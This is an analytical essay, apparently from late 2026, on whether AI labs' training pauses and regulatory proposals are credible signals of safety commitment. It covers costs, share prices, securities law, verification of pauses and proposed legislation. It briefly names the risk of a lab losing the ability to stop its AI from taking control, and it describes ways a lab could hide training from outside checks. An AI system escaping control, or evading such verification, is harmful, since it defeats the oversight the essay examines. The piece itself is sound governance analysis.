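In a November proposal for waiting periods, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) decides against having the law also stop a developer from training its next model during the wait. One reason is that delaying training creates an "algorithmic overhang", a stock of better methods that the developer has worked out but not yet used. When training resumes, the developer can apply them all at once and catch up on much of the lost time.

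The 14-day waiting period works differently, because it restricts a new model's help with AI research, which is what could make progress accelerate. Amodei wants a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Lifland gives these median estimates of how far each version would push back two milestones:

| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
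|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

Even the 14-day version has a much larger effect than the six-week delay, mainly because a lab has to wait again each time it trains a better model. The loss from each wait also grows as models contribute more to research. If a later model would double the pace of research, a lab that works without it for 14 days loses seven days, because it could have done the same work with the model in seven. Four such waits would set the lab back four weeks. Each wait also delays the next model, which the pretraining delay does only once.

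These estimates depend on generous assumptions. The 14-day figures assume that the policy stays in force throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research. Anthropic has promised only an experiment, though Amodei says the wait may get longer. The 60-to-90-day figures assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's promise covers models that advance the frontier, and there is some room to argue about which ones do. Lifland also stresses that the medians come from wide ranges of possible outcomes.

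Häggström used a simpler calculation to put an upper limit on the time that 14-day waits would gain. He assumed that Anthropic would build six more generations of Claude before losing the ability to stop its AI from taking control, and that progress would stop completely during each wait, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 days. The AI Futures Project's estimates are lower partly because researchers keep working with the older models while they wait. Häggström called his assumptions optimistic, and thought 84 days was a pitiful amount of time to gain when Amodei could give up the whole project.

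Amodei is describing Anthropic's position in the race, while Lifland is estimating how much time the world gains before AI becomes dangerous. A six-week delay could be expensive for Anthropic and still do little for safety. But the research that continues during the delay reduces the commercial loss too, because the January model will benefit from it. So "very substantial" is probably an exaggeration for the pretraining delay alone. It is easier to defend if the 100 or more people leaving Anthropic's model-building teams would have done a large share of that research.

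### Who doubted the motive, and who wanted more

Some people doubted Anthropic's motives in November. Commenters suspected a gap in the training schedule or a performance for the new Congress, which implied that the company had given up less than it claimed. Terry (2026) was sceptical for a different reason, stressing in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei was once again asking the government to impose "his own proposed regulations" on every frontier company. According to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI complained that Anthropic's lobbying had undermined AI regulation. His complaint is hard to reconcile with the moat reading, which holds that Anthropic lobbies to bring in strict rules.

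Anthropic's defenders on LessWrong argued that a fake pause would be a bad gamble. One thought an employee would expose it. Another expected Amodei to be honest about safety unless superintelligence was only months away, because cheating earlier would lose people's trust in Anthropic for very little gain. This defence of the November delay is reasonable but uncomfortable, since it implies that outsiders should be most suspicious of a pause when superintelligence is close, which is also when they most need to rely on one.

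The critics who thought the step was too small mostly did not question Amodei's motives. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called even the proposed legal waiting periods "too fast", Semblen reports. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced development until federal safeguards are in place. Mowshowitz wrote that the standard Anthropic wants its competitors to match is "woefully inadequate".

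Häggström gave the fullest argument. He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent it, whatever competitors do. He therefore supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), a position that people in the AI safety community had been debating that autumn. Amodei believes AI can be built safely and that stopping would let authoritarian states build it first. A short delay makes sense if Amodei is right about both, but it is a terrible mistake if Häggström is right about the danger, though a sincere person could still make it.

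Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic is trying 14, and that gap raises doubts of both kinds. A company that waited 90 days alone would lose ground to its competitors, but it wouldn't if the law made them all wait. This explains the gap without assuming insincerity. It also means that only the 14 days show how much Anthropic will give up alone, since the longer wait is what it says it would accept if its competitors had to accept it too.

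### What an incident changes

After a public break-in, even a lab that doesn't care about safety has good reasons to pause. Its customers and staff are worried, legislators are asking questions, and another incident would be worse. Suppose that 90% of sincere labs and 60% of cynical ones would pause after a break-in. An observer who starts with a 20% belief that a lab is sincere should raise that belief only to 27% when the lab pauses. Without an incident, far fewer labs of either kind would pause. If 20% of sincere labs and 5% of cynical ones did so, a pause would raise the observer's belief from 20% to 50%.

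So a pause that follows an incident usually reveals less about motive. But it is better evidence of a real danger, because outsiders can investigate the incident. Both companies asked METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to help review their incidents.

A pause after an incident can still be evidence of a lab's motive if the lab does more than it needed to. When Anthropic published its August post, it kept some of its riskiest training environments closed, although it could have reopened them all and announced that the problem was solved. In September, OpenAI committed to pausing until it had better safeguards, rather than for a fixed two weeks as it had in August. These are small points in the companies' favour, since OpenAI also decided when its safeguards were good enough.

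The November delay is more credible because no incident prompted it, but the gain is smaller than the invented figures suggest. Without an incident to explain the timing, a gap in the schedule becomes a more plausible explanation. If such gaps meant that 10% of cynical labs would announce a pause, rather than 5%, our observer's belief would rise to only 33%.

Anthropic was also under pressure, even though nothing had just gone wrong. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Days before its shares began trading on November 19, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the 19th, Nolan reports, more than 100 protesters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement outside its headquarters. A lab that wanted to calm its critics and keep its researchers might well have announced a delay then. But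 the critics were asking for much more, and many were not satisfied.

The events of the summer probably influenced the November delay too. Until August, according to Axios, Anthropic had argued that it would not immediately need to pause as long as it followed its own safety rules. After the July incidents, it had reason to doubt that. It is fair to call the November delay "proactive" if that means no new incident forced it, but the company had learned from earlier ones.

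### Why length and scope have to be judged together

A lab that stops only one kind of training can move its staff and chips to another. During Anthropic's August pause, for example, engineers could still train models in the lower-risk environments. A short pause may not set a lab back either, because projects often run late and the lab might have lost the time anyway. OpenAI's open-weight model slipped by nearly four weeks in 2025, and Anthropic's April freeze lasted about a month without the public noticing.

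A rough formula combines the two:

weeks of progress lost = share of progress stopped × (length of pause − slack in the schedule)

The share of progress a lab stops is the part still stopped after people and chips have moved to other work. If a lab with two weeks of slack pauses for six weeks and stops a quarter of its progress, it loses one week of progress. It would lose two and a half weeks if the pause lasted twelve weeks, and four if the pause lasted six weeks but stopped all progress.

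This changes how long a pause must be to show that a lab is sincere. In the earlier example, a cynical lab lost 1 for each week of a full halt and gained 6 from being believed, so it would fake only pauses shorter than six weeks. If the pause stops a quarter of the lab's progress and the schedule has two weeks of slack, the lab loses 0.25 × (n − 2) over n weeks, so it would gain from faking any pause shorter than 26 weeks. A narrow pause can still distinguish sincere labs from cynical ones, but only if it lasts more than half a year.

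All four of the 2026 pauses look short by this standard. OpenAI's August pause fell within the range of an ordinary delay, and Anthropic's was short and narrow. OpenAI's September halt left the least room for work to move elsewhere, but it followed a public embarrassment. Anthropic's November delay has the longest stated minimum and did not follow an incident, but it postponed only one stage of training. The transfer of more than 100 staff to safety work makes it broader than it first appears, and the delay would become much more convincing if those people were still working on safety long after pretraining restarted.

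## What outsiders can see of a pause's cost

The cost of a pause is the difference between how the lab did and how it would have done if it had kept training. Outsiders can see how it did, but they don't know when the next model would otherwise have come out, how good it would have been or how many people would have paid for it. The lab's managers know more, but they are partly guessing too.

A pause can't show that a lab is sincere if nobody can observe what the lab gives up. In Spence's model, employers can see how much education each applicant has, and in the earlier example of a sincere and a cynical lab, the public can see how many weeks of training each has given up. Suppose instead that the cynical lab could announce a pause and secretly keep training. It would gain the full 6 from being believed and lose nothing, so it would announce 30 weeks as readily as 10.

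Faking a pause would be risky, since many employees would know. A more likely problem is that a lab really pauses but misstates the cost. It has a reason to exaggerate the cost to the public and play it down to investors. Amodei writes that at many points Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it without knowing what Anthropic would have earned otherwise.

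### Who can see each cost

| Cost | Who can observe it | How soon | How a lab could hide or exaggerate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later revenue | Investors, from financial reports | Months after the delayed release | Blame the pause for weak sales, or blame something else for the loss |
| Lost lead | Anyone who compares released models | When the next models come out | Hold back a finished model, or rush out an unfinished one |
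| Idle or redirected computing power | The lab and its cloud suppliers | At once | Describe chips as idle while they serve customers |
| Departing staff | Colleagues and competitors, then the press | Days to months | Count people who were leaving anyway |
| Lower valuation | Everyone, if the lab has listed its shares | Within minutes | Announce the pause alongside good news |

Computing power is probably the cost a lab could most easily exaggerate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. It has to pay for much of this whether or not it trains models, so a pause that left the chips idle would be very expensive. But in the third quarter Anthropic was also buying extra computing power at short notice, at prices well above those in its long-term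 contracts. It therefore almost certainly has other uses for any chips a pause frees, and it might even save money by buying less at the higher price.

The cloud suppliers could check how Anthropic uses the chips it rents from them. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These suppliers are hardly neutral, though, because they also resell Anthropic's models and gain when it looks good, and Google competes with it as well.

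The lead a lab loses by pausing is hard to measure because the public compares only the models that labs release. During Anthropic's hold on general releases, for instance, a competitor's public model could overtake the released Claude models and make Anthropic look further behind than it is.

Staff changes are easier to count but harder to interpret. Anthropic supplied the figure of more than 100 transferred employees. Rojas says they came from the teams "dedicated to pushing the frontier", but someone who moves from reinforcement learning to alignment may still do work that makes the next model more useful. A pause could also drive away researchers who want to build the most capable models while persuading worried ones to stay, so counting only departures would overestimate the loss.

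### An estimate for a six-week delay

Outsiders can use Anthropic's published figures to roughly estimate the sales it would lose during a pause. Its revenue rose 47%, from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. Analysts expected it to rise another 28%, to $21.8 billion, in the fourth quarter, according to 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), a Chinese market report. The same report puts Anthropic's annual recurring revenue at $81 billion at the end of October.

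Suppose Anthropic had planned to release its next model eight months after that, at the end of June 2027, and its revenue keeps growing by 28% a quarter. By then it would be bringing in about $157 billion a year, or $3 billion a week. If the new model would raise revenue by 10% (the invented figure used earlier for Claude Mythos Preview), Anthropic would lose about $300 million in revenue for each week of delay.

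| What happens to the release | Lost sales |
|---|---|
| Anthropic makes up all the lost time | 0 |
| Two weeks late | $0.6 billion |
| Six weeks late | $1.8 billion |
| Six weeks late, and all later growth stays six weeks behind | About $29 billion in the first year |

The $29 billion figure is an extreme case. If revenue kept growing by 28% a quarter, Anthropic's sales in the year from July 2027 would be about $268 billion. Revenue grows about 12% in six weeks at that rate, so staying six weeks behind would reduce those sales by about 11%, or $29 billion. This assumes that all of Anthropic's growth depends on when its models come out, but some of it comes from customers who are still finding uses for the current ones.

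The release also may not slip by the full six weeks. A training run that starts six weeks late would normally finish six weeks late, but research that continues during the delay may recover some of that time, and the company could shorten the later stages of training. Even after the release, outsiders won't know how long it was delayed unless they know the original date.

These figures are sales, not profit. If Anthropic kept 40 cents of each dollar, a six-week delay would cost it about $700 million. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could bear that loss easily.

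A loss of this size could also go unnoticed in the accounts. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, as much as a two-week delay would in this example. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. The 2027 accounts would show only total revenue, so a reader could not separate the effect of a late model from that of cheaper competitors or a weak product.

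### The share price on November 30

Share prices seem to offer a quicker answer, because investors have money at stake and react at once. On the day Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic's shares were up about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters. Nolan similarly put the rise at roughly 7% when the market opened, and 金融界 reported 8.85%, at just over $100, shortly afterwards. The shares closed up 15.86%, about twice the early rise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). That gain added about $190 billion to the company's value.

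The rise doesn't prove the pause was free, because the shares might have risen more without it. Several other things could have pushed them up that day. 金融界 mentions market rumours that Anthropic's November sales had beaten expectations and a well-known analyst's forecast that recurring revenue would rise by about 10% that month. The Nasdaq also gained 1.45%.

Anthropic's shares had also been recovering before the announcement. The week before, they had fallen as low as $73.85, below the $83 at which the company first sold them (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). On Friday, one trading day before the essay, they rose 10.98% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026). They had fallen just as sharply on their second day of trading, by more than 10% (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise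 hits $119.5bn*, 2026).

Economists usually estimate an announcement's effect on a share price by subtracting the movement they would have expected given the share's history and the rest of the market. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six earlier days, so there was little history to use. The likely cost of $1.8 billion was also tiny compared with the price's ordinary movements. Spread across about 13.2 billion shares, it comes to 14 cents a share. Even if investors had expected the delay to make the company worth 11% less, the fall would have been about as large as on an ordinary bad day.

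The rise also doesn't show that the pause made Anthropic money. Amodei's essay covered the delay, the staff transfers, the hold on releases and a proposed law, and investors could have liked some of these and disliked others. They might have thought better security made a damaging theft less likely, or that a delay left more chips to serve customers. If investors thought the pause would raise profits, Anthropic gave up less than it seemed to.

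A fall would have been just as hard to interpret. Investors might have expected lower sales, or the essay might have persuaded them that AI was dangerous or that strict laws were coming. It would be a clearer test if Anthropic unexpectedly extended the delay in January, on a day with little other news. The shares would also have a longer trading history by then.

### What changes when a lab sells shares to the public

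A listed company has to publish more about itself than a private one, and investors can sue it if it misleads them. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. Its risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

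An article in The State of AI argues that Anthropic's warnings about existential risk carry a different weight once they appear in a prospectus. For five years, the warnings had very little downside for the company and helped it stand out from other labs. In a prospectus, they are legal statements about what the managers believe could go wrong.

The argument is only partly right. Investors usually sue over risks that a company left out, so listing a remote disaster protects the company, and a cynical lab would list it too. Chakravorti (2026) also complains, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else.

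Anthropic's descriptions of its own plans may be more revealing, because investors don't want to hear that a company will give up profits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators voluntarily but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, the company delayed a training run without waiting for the others. Because Anthropic hadn't prepared its investors for the delay, it is slightly better evidence of sincerity than it would otherwise have been.

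Some false statements about a pause carry much more legal risk than others. Under the US Securities Act, a company is liable for an important false statement in the registration documents for its shares, even if it made an honest mistake. If the statement is in an essay or interview, investors generally have to show that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that it lost them money. The claim that Anthropic has postponed a run from November to January is a statement of fact that a court could check. The law gives more protection to statements about the future, such as a promise to extend the delay if progress is poor, when they come with suitable warnings.

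Cynics mostly accuse labs of lying about their reasons, which is harder to sue over than lying about facts. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), a case about a merger, the US Supreme Court held that directors can be liable for giving shareholders false reasons, but only if the statement also misleads shareholders about the facts. By that reasoning, a lab that postponed training for publicity but did improve its security in the meantime would probably be safe from liability. A lab that told investors it was pausing for safety when its new model had failed would be at much greater risk, because investors would have paid too much for its shares. Liability is therefore a better protection against the cover reading than against the hype or moat readings.

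US authorities have acted over false claims about AI and about safety:

- In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not.
- In April 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that workers mostly completed by hand.
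- In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's charge that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX after a fatal crash. It did not admit or deny the charge.

None of these companies had exaggerated how much it was sacrificing for safety. A case about that kind of exaggeration would be harder to win, because nobody can establish how large the sacrifice really was. A court could also decide that the amount was too small for a reasonable investor to care about. In the estimate above, a six-week delay costs Anthropic $1.8 billion in sales, or about 0.14% of its value on November 30.

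California's SB 53 applies more directly because it forbids the largest developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, or about how they manage those risks, unless the statements are made in good faith. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, so the embarrassment would deter Anthropic more than the fine.

The date of the decision matters too. Amodei announced the delay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and said only that the company had recently adopted its higher safety standard, which leaves open whether managers decided on the delay before the listing. If they did, and expected it to cost a great deal, people buying the shares would have wanted to know. If they did but thought it too small to mention, the delay is weaker evidence of sacrifice. Neither point applies if they decided after the listing.

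Anthropic's annual report for 2026, due by the end of March, will be the first to cover part of the delay. It should give total spending on computing, but companies rarely say how much they spent on a particular model. Being publicly listed also gives Anthropic a new reason to keep pauses short. In *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), Reuters saw investor pressure as a reason Anthropic chose a much shorter waiting period than the one Amodei wants in law. If investors do press for speed, a long pause by a listed lab is better evidence of sincerity than the same pause by a lab whose owners don't mind waiting.

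### What satellites and power meters can detect

Training happens in data centres, which are large, hot and hard to hide. Commercial satellites can photograph their buildings, cooling equipment and backup generators. Epoch AI uses such pictures, along with building permits, to estimate how much power the largest sites can draw. This works well for tracking construction, which takes months or years. But a lab that pauses training for six weeks leaves its buildings and equipment in place, and if its chips serve customers instead, the site gives off much the same heat.

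Power meters could show more. In pretraining, thousands of chips calculate at the same moment, then wait while they exchange results, so their power demand rises and falls together. In 2024, Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts from training its Llama 3 models. Power demand from serving customers follows the working day and changes more smoothly. Someone with second-by-second readings could therefore make a reasonable guess about whether a site was pretraining a large model.

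A lab could easily make it hard to guess from its power use whether it is training a model. Data-centre operators already smooth out swings in power use because they strain the electricity grid, and a lab can run non-urgent customer jobs at night, when demand is low. A halt in reinforcement learning is harder to detect from outside than a halt in pretraining, because during reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers. In either case, the utility and the data-centre operator hold the detailed power readings, which aren't public.

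Computing records are better evidence, if outsiders can trust them. A lab keeps logs of which jobs ran on which chips and for how long, but it could edit them. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model weights they hold. Inspectors would examine a sample of the chips and check whether the developer's declared training would produce those weights.

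The method needs a complete list of the lab's chips, because the lab could train on unlisted ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests combining several independent checks, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. It notes that most of the technology has yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

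Anthropic itself asked for such checks in June, so that a bad actor could not use a slowdown "to jump ahead in secret", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Its November delay would be a good first test because it would be easier to check than an international agreement. Pretraining a frontier model occupies tens of thousands of connected chips for weeks, so a cloud supplier would almost certainly notice. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft each confirmed that Anthropic had run no job above a certain size on their chips before January, and Anthropic accounted for its own data centres, outsiders would have fairly good evidence that the run had not started. Anthropic could still train smaller experimental models, and might disagree with its critics about when an experiment becomes the next model.

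Security measures can make such checks harder. Parekh writes that Anthropic's recent safety measures include restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models. These clusters make the models harder to steal, but they also leave fewer people who could notice that training had quietly restarted.

Even perfect records would show only that the chips did not pretrain a model. To work out what the lab gave up by pausing, outsiders would also need to know its earlier plans. A lab could give its auditor a dated copy of its training and release schedule every quarter, and the auditor could later report how far behind schedule the next model was. A cynical lab might list unrealistically early dates to exaggerate the delay from a later pause, but it would have to do so every quarter, before it knew whether it would ever announce one.

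## Asking for binding rules while pausing

If a lab pauses without asking for rules that bind its competitors, they may overtake it. If it thinks their models are as dangerous as its own, it has an honest reason to ask for a law that slows everyone. But such a law could also benefit the lab commercially, so asking for one gives critics a motive to cite when they dismiss the pause as an attempt to build a regulatory moat.

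Asking for binding rules is weak evidence that a lab is sincere, because a cynical lab would probably ask for them too. Suppose an observer puts the chance that a lab is sincere at 33% after a six-week pause. If 90% of sincere labs and 80% of cynical ones would then ask for a law, the request raises that chance only to 36%. The terms of the request can matter much more. If 60% of sincere labs but only 20% of cynical ones would ask for a law that lets states pass stricter rules, asking for that law raises the chance from 33% to 60%.

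### What Amodei asked for

In September, Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to reveal much about how advanced AI might go wrong. He now thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would accept embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for the others. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

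Amodei added that coordination would give developers this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a sensible reason to prefer coordination to stopping alone. But someone who suspects a regulatory moat would expect the same argument, since a leading lab would be asking for an arrangement that preserved its lead.

The November essay turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh describe its five principles:

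- Risk assessment: a company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Testing and auditing: government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for dangers involving biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, but only through a defined administrative process.
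- Embedded evaluators: outsiders would work inside each lab, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.
- A speed limit on recursive self-improvement: a lab could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones until a waiting period had passed. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- Pacing the frontier: an agency would hold back models that reached set levels of capability without matching safety and security.

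Federal law would mainly set a minimum that state laws could exceed. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits when it causes harm by failing to take reasonable care.

He also wants stronger controls on chip exports to China, a block on Chinese access to data centres outside China, and a crackdown on distillation. These measures fit the moat reading better than anything else in the essay, because they restrict foreign competitors and probably burden Anthropic very little. But they also follow from his safety argument, because a country that slowed only its own labs would have the same problem as a lab that paused alone.

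### The draft bill of October

Between the two essays, Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft was much weaker than the November outline, judging by the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

| | October draft | November outline |
|---|---|---|
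| When the government could block a model | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Unacceptable risk to the public |
| State laws | Overrides some of them | States free to go further in most areas |
| Outside testers | Registered with the Commerce Department; labs may pay them | Government agencies, or organisations they license |

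*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about the draft. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argued that Anthropic's draft might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model, and thought the company had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

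Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put the company's June proposals into legislative language. He said it left out some of what the company wanted, partly because the September ideas about pace were so new that his team was still working out whether they could become policy. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company shows what it will settle for when it circulates a bill. Even the June proposals don't fully explain the draft, because in them Anthropic opposed overriding state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework.

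The draft is evidence against the usual claim that Anthropic wants regulation as a moat. David Sacks had accused the company of wanting strict rules that only it could easily meet, but a bill that rarely let the government block a model would keep hardly anyone out of the market. The draft does support the suspicion that Anthropic wanted protection from stricter regulators, since a mild federal law that replaced tough state laws would save every large lab money.

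Amodei later conceded part of this in a post on X on December 7, which 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) published in Chinese translation. He said that Anthropic should not have presented the text as if it were a complete bill, and that its clauses on overriding state law were too broad. He denied that the company had given up on strict regulation. He wrote that it would support all five of his principles and that people would soon be able to see this.

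A request to Congress may be a weak test. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation they passed. If he is right, Anthropic can ask for a strict federal law with little risk of having to obey one soon.

State bills are a better test because some are likely to pass. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports a disagreement over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The split suggests that the big labs don't all see such a rule as a useful barrier to competitors, though Anthropic might, since it already works with outside evaluators.

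### Objections to the proposer

The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam replied to Amodei with the phrase "Skynet with a press office", a reference to the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. The joke is about a company that publicises a danger while building it. It would apply equally to a lab that had asked for no law, so it has little bearing on whether people would dismiss a pause as a regulatory moat.

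A more serious objection concerns who is making the proposal. Karpf points out that in September Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, preparing to list its shares and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. He nevertheless agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and he calls the current contest between unregulated companies a recipe for the worst outcomes. He wants AI companies to be regulated but doesn't want Amodei to decide how.

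Amodei partly agrees. He wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that failed to regulate itself could endanger the public.

A lab's self-interest is a poor reason to reject its proposal outright, but a good reason to have someone else write the details. In September, for example, Amodei suggested two ways for governments to control the pace of development. They could limit the computing power labs spend on making models more capable, or block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. By November he preferred the second. Parekh says this is because it rewards labs for making their models safer. It would also favour the lab with the best safeguards, and Anthropic probably believes its own are the best. Both explanations fit, so an independent agency should define adequate safeguards.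 Competitors could fairly complain if the agency copied Anthropic's existing procedures.

Mowshowitz's view of Anthropic depends on what it asks for. He attacked the October draft, then strongly agreed with the November essay on state law and liability. He thinks a federal law should override state rules on frontier AI only in the specific areas it covers, if at all. He also tentatively supports three bills on chips and China that Amodei wants Congress to pass.

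Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice, and that opponents therefore accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want. Terry reported that people outside Anthropic responded coolly to Amodei's proposals.

### Rules that would help the proposer less

A lab can make the charge that it wants a regulatory moat less plausible by asking for a law that would give it little advantage. Six design choices would help, and Amodei's proposals include some of them.

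| Design choice | Advantage it removes | In Amodei's proposals? |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt small developers | Fixed costs that only large companies can afford | Yes |
| Increase the burden with capability | A head start for the leading lab | Yes |
| Bind the proposer first | Rules that cost only competitors | Partly |
| Keep established labs from controlling licences | A veto over new competitors | Partly |
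| Leave state laws and lawsuits in place | Protection from stricter rules | Mostly, since November |
| Set an expiry date | A permanent barrier | Not among the five principles |

The June framework exempts small developers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and meet a financial threshold, such as more than $500 million in AI revenue.

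Critics answer that thresholds like these tend to fall until they cover the companies they were meant to exempt. Anthropic's record partly supports this. California's SB 53, which the company backed in 2025, has a computing threshold of 10^26 operations. Less than a year later, Anthropic proposed a threshold of 10^25, ten times lower. A developer that rented chips for $2 an hour, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could reach 10^25 for about $14 million. Many start-ups can raise that much, so the financial test is their main protection.

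A threshold can also tighten without anyone voting to change it. As chips improve, more developers can afford 10^25 operations. With inflation at 3% a year, $500 million in ten years would buy only what $372 million buys today.

But thresholds sometimes rise. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion, partly undoing the 2010 reform that Marc Andreessen blames for helping the biggest banks. Creep is therefore a risk, but it isn't inevitable. Legislators could reduce the risk by linking the financial test to inflation and the computing test to the largest recent training runs.

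Rules disadvantage a leader most directly when their burden rises with capability. In his August reply to the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had argued for more rigorous tests of frontier models than of weaker ones. Its preferred form of pacing would slow the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". If Congress passed such a law, Anthropic would lose some of its lead to cheaper competitors, including open-weight ones.

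Anthropic has bound itself to only part of what it wants from others. Its own waiting period is much shorter than the proposed legal minimum, and it has not given any outside body the power to stop its training.

Parekh considers that power the most far-reaching idea in the November essay and calls it "something close to a license to train". Whether it would protect established labs depends on who controls it. Government agencies could use it fairly, particularly if they had to follow a published process and explain their decisions. But in August Amodei also supported an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers and gets its money from the firms it oversees. If the largest labs paid for such a body and helped choose its board, they could influence which competitors it approved.

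An expiry date would reduce the value of any barrier that remained. Suppose a law is worth 10 a year to a lab that discounts future money at 10% a year. A permanent law is then worth 100, but one that expires after three years is worth only about 25. If the lab expects a 70% chance of renewal each time, the value rises to about 52. But letting a safety law lapse just as models became more dangerous could do a lot of harm, so a compulsory review might be better than automatic expiry.

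### Saying nothing, or letting outsiders write the rules

A lab could avoid the problem by pausing without asking for a law. OpenAI came close to this in September when it paused training of its most capable models. Parekh notes that the essay Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published in November also did not name a government role, a waiting period or a means of enforcement.

If a lab doesn't ask for laws when it pauses, that is only weak evidence that it isn't seeking a regulatory moat, because it can ask at other times, as OpenAI had done in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan for federal rules gave much more detail on overriding state laws than on the thresholds, measurements and assessors needed to make the rules work. A silent pause would be more convincing if the lab also did not lobby for some time afterwards.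 The lab would then have to accept that its competitors might keep training and that legislators might hear only from them.

A lab could also let people who don't sell AI write the proposed rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, published a plan for regulating frontier AI well before any of the 2026 training pauses. The plan targeted the most sophisticated systems, which Carnegie said five to ten American firms were producing. A lab that endorsed a plan like this without changes would have less chance to hide an advantage for itself in the rules' definitions. Anthropic could do something similar by supporting the FRONTIER Act as its sponsors wrote it.

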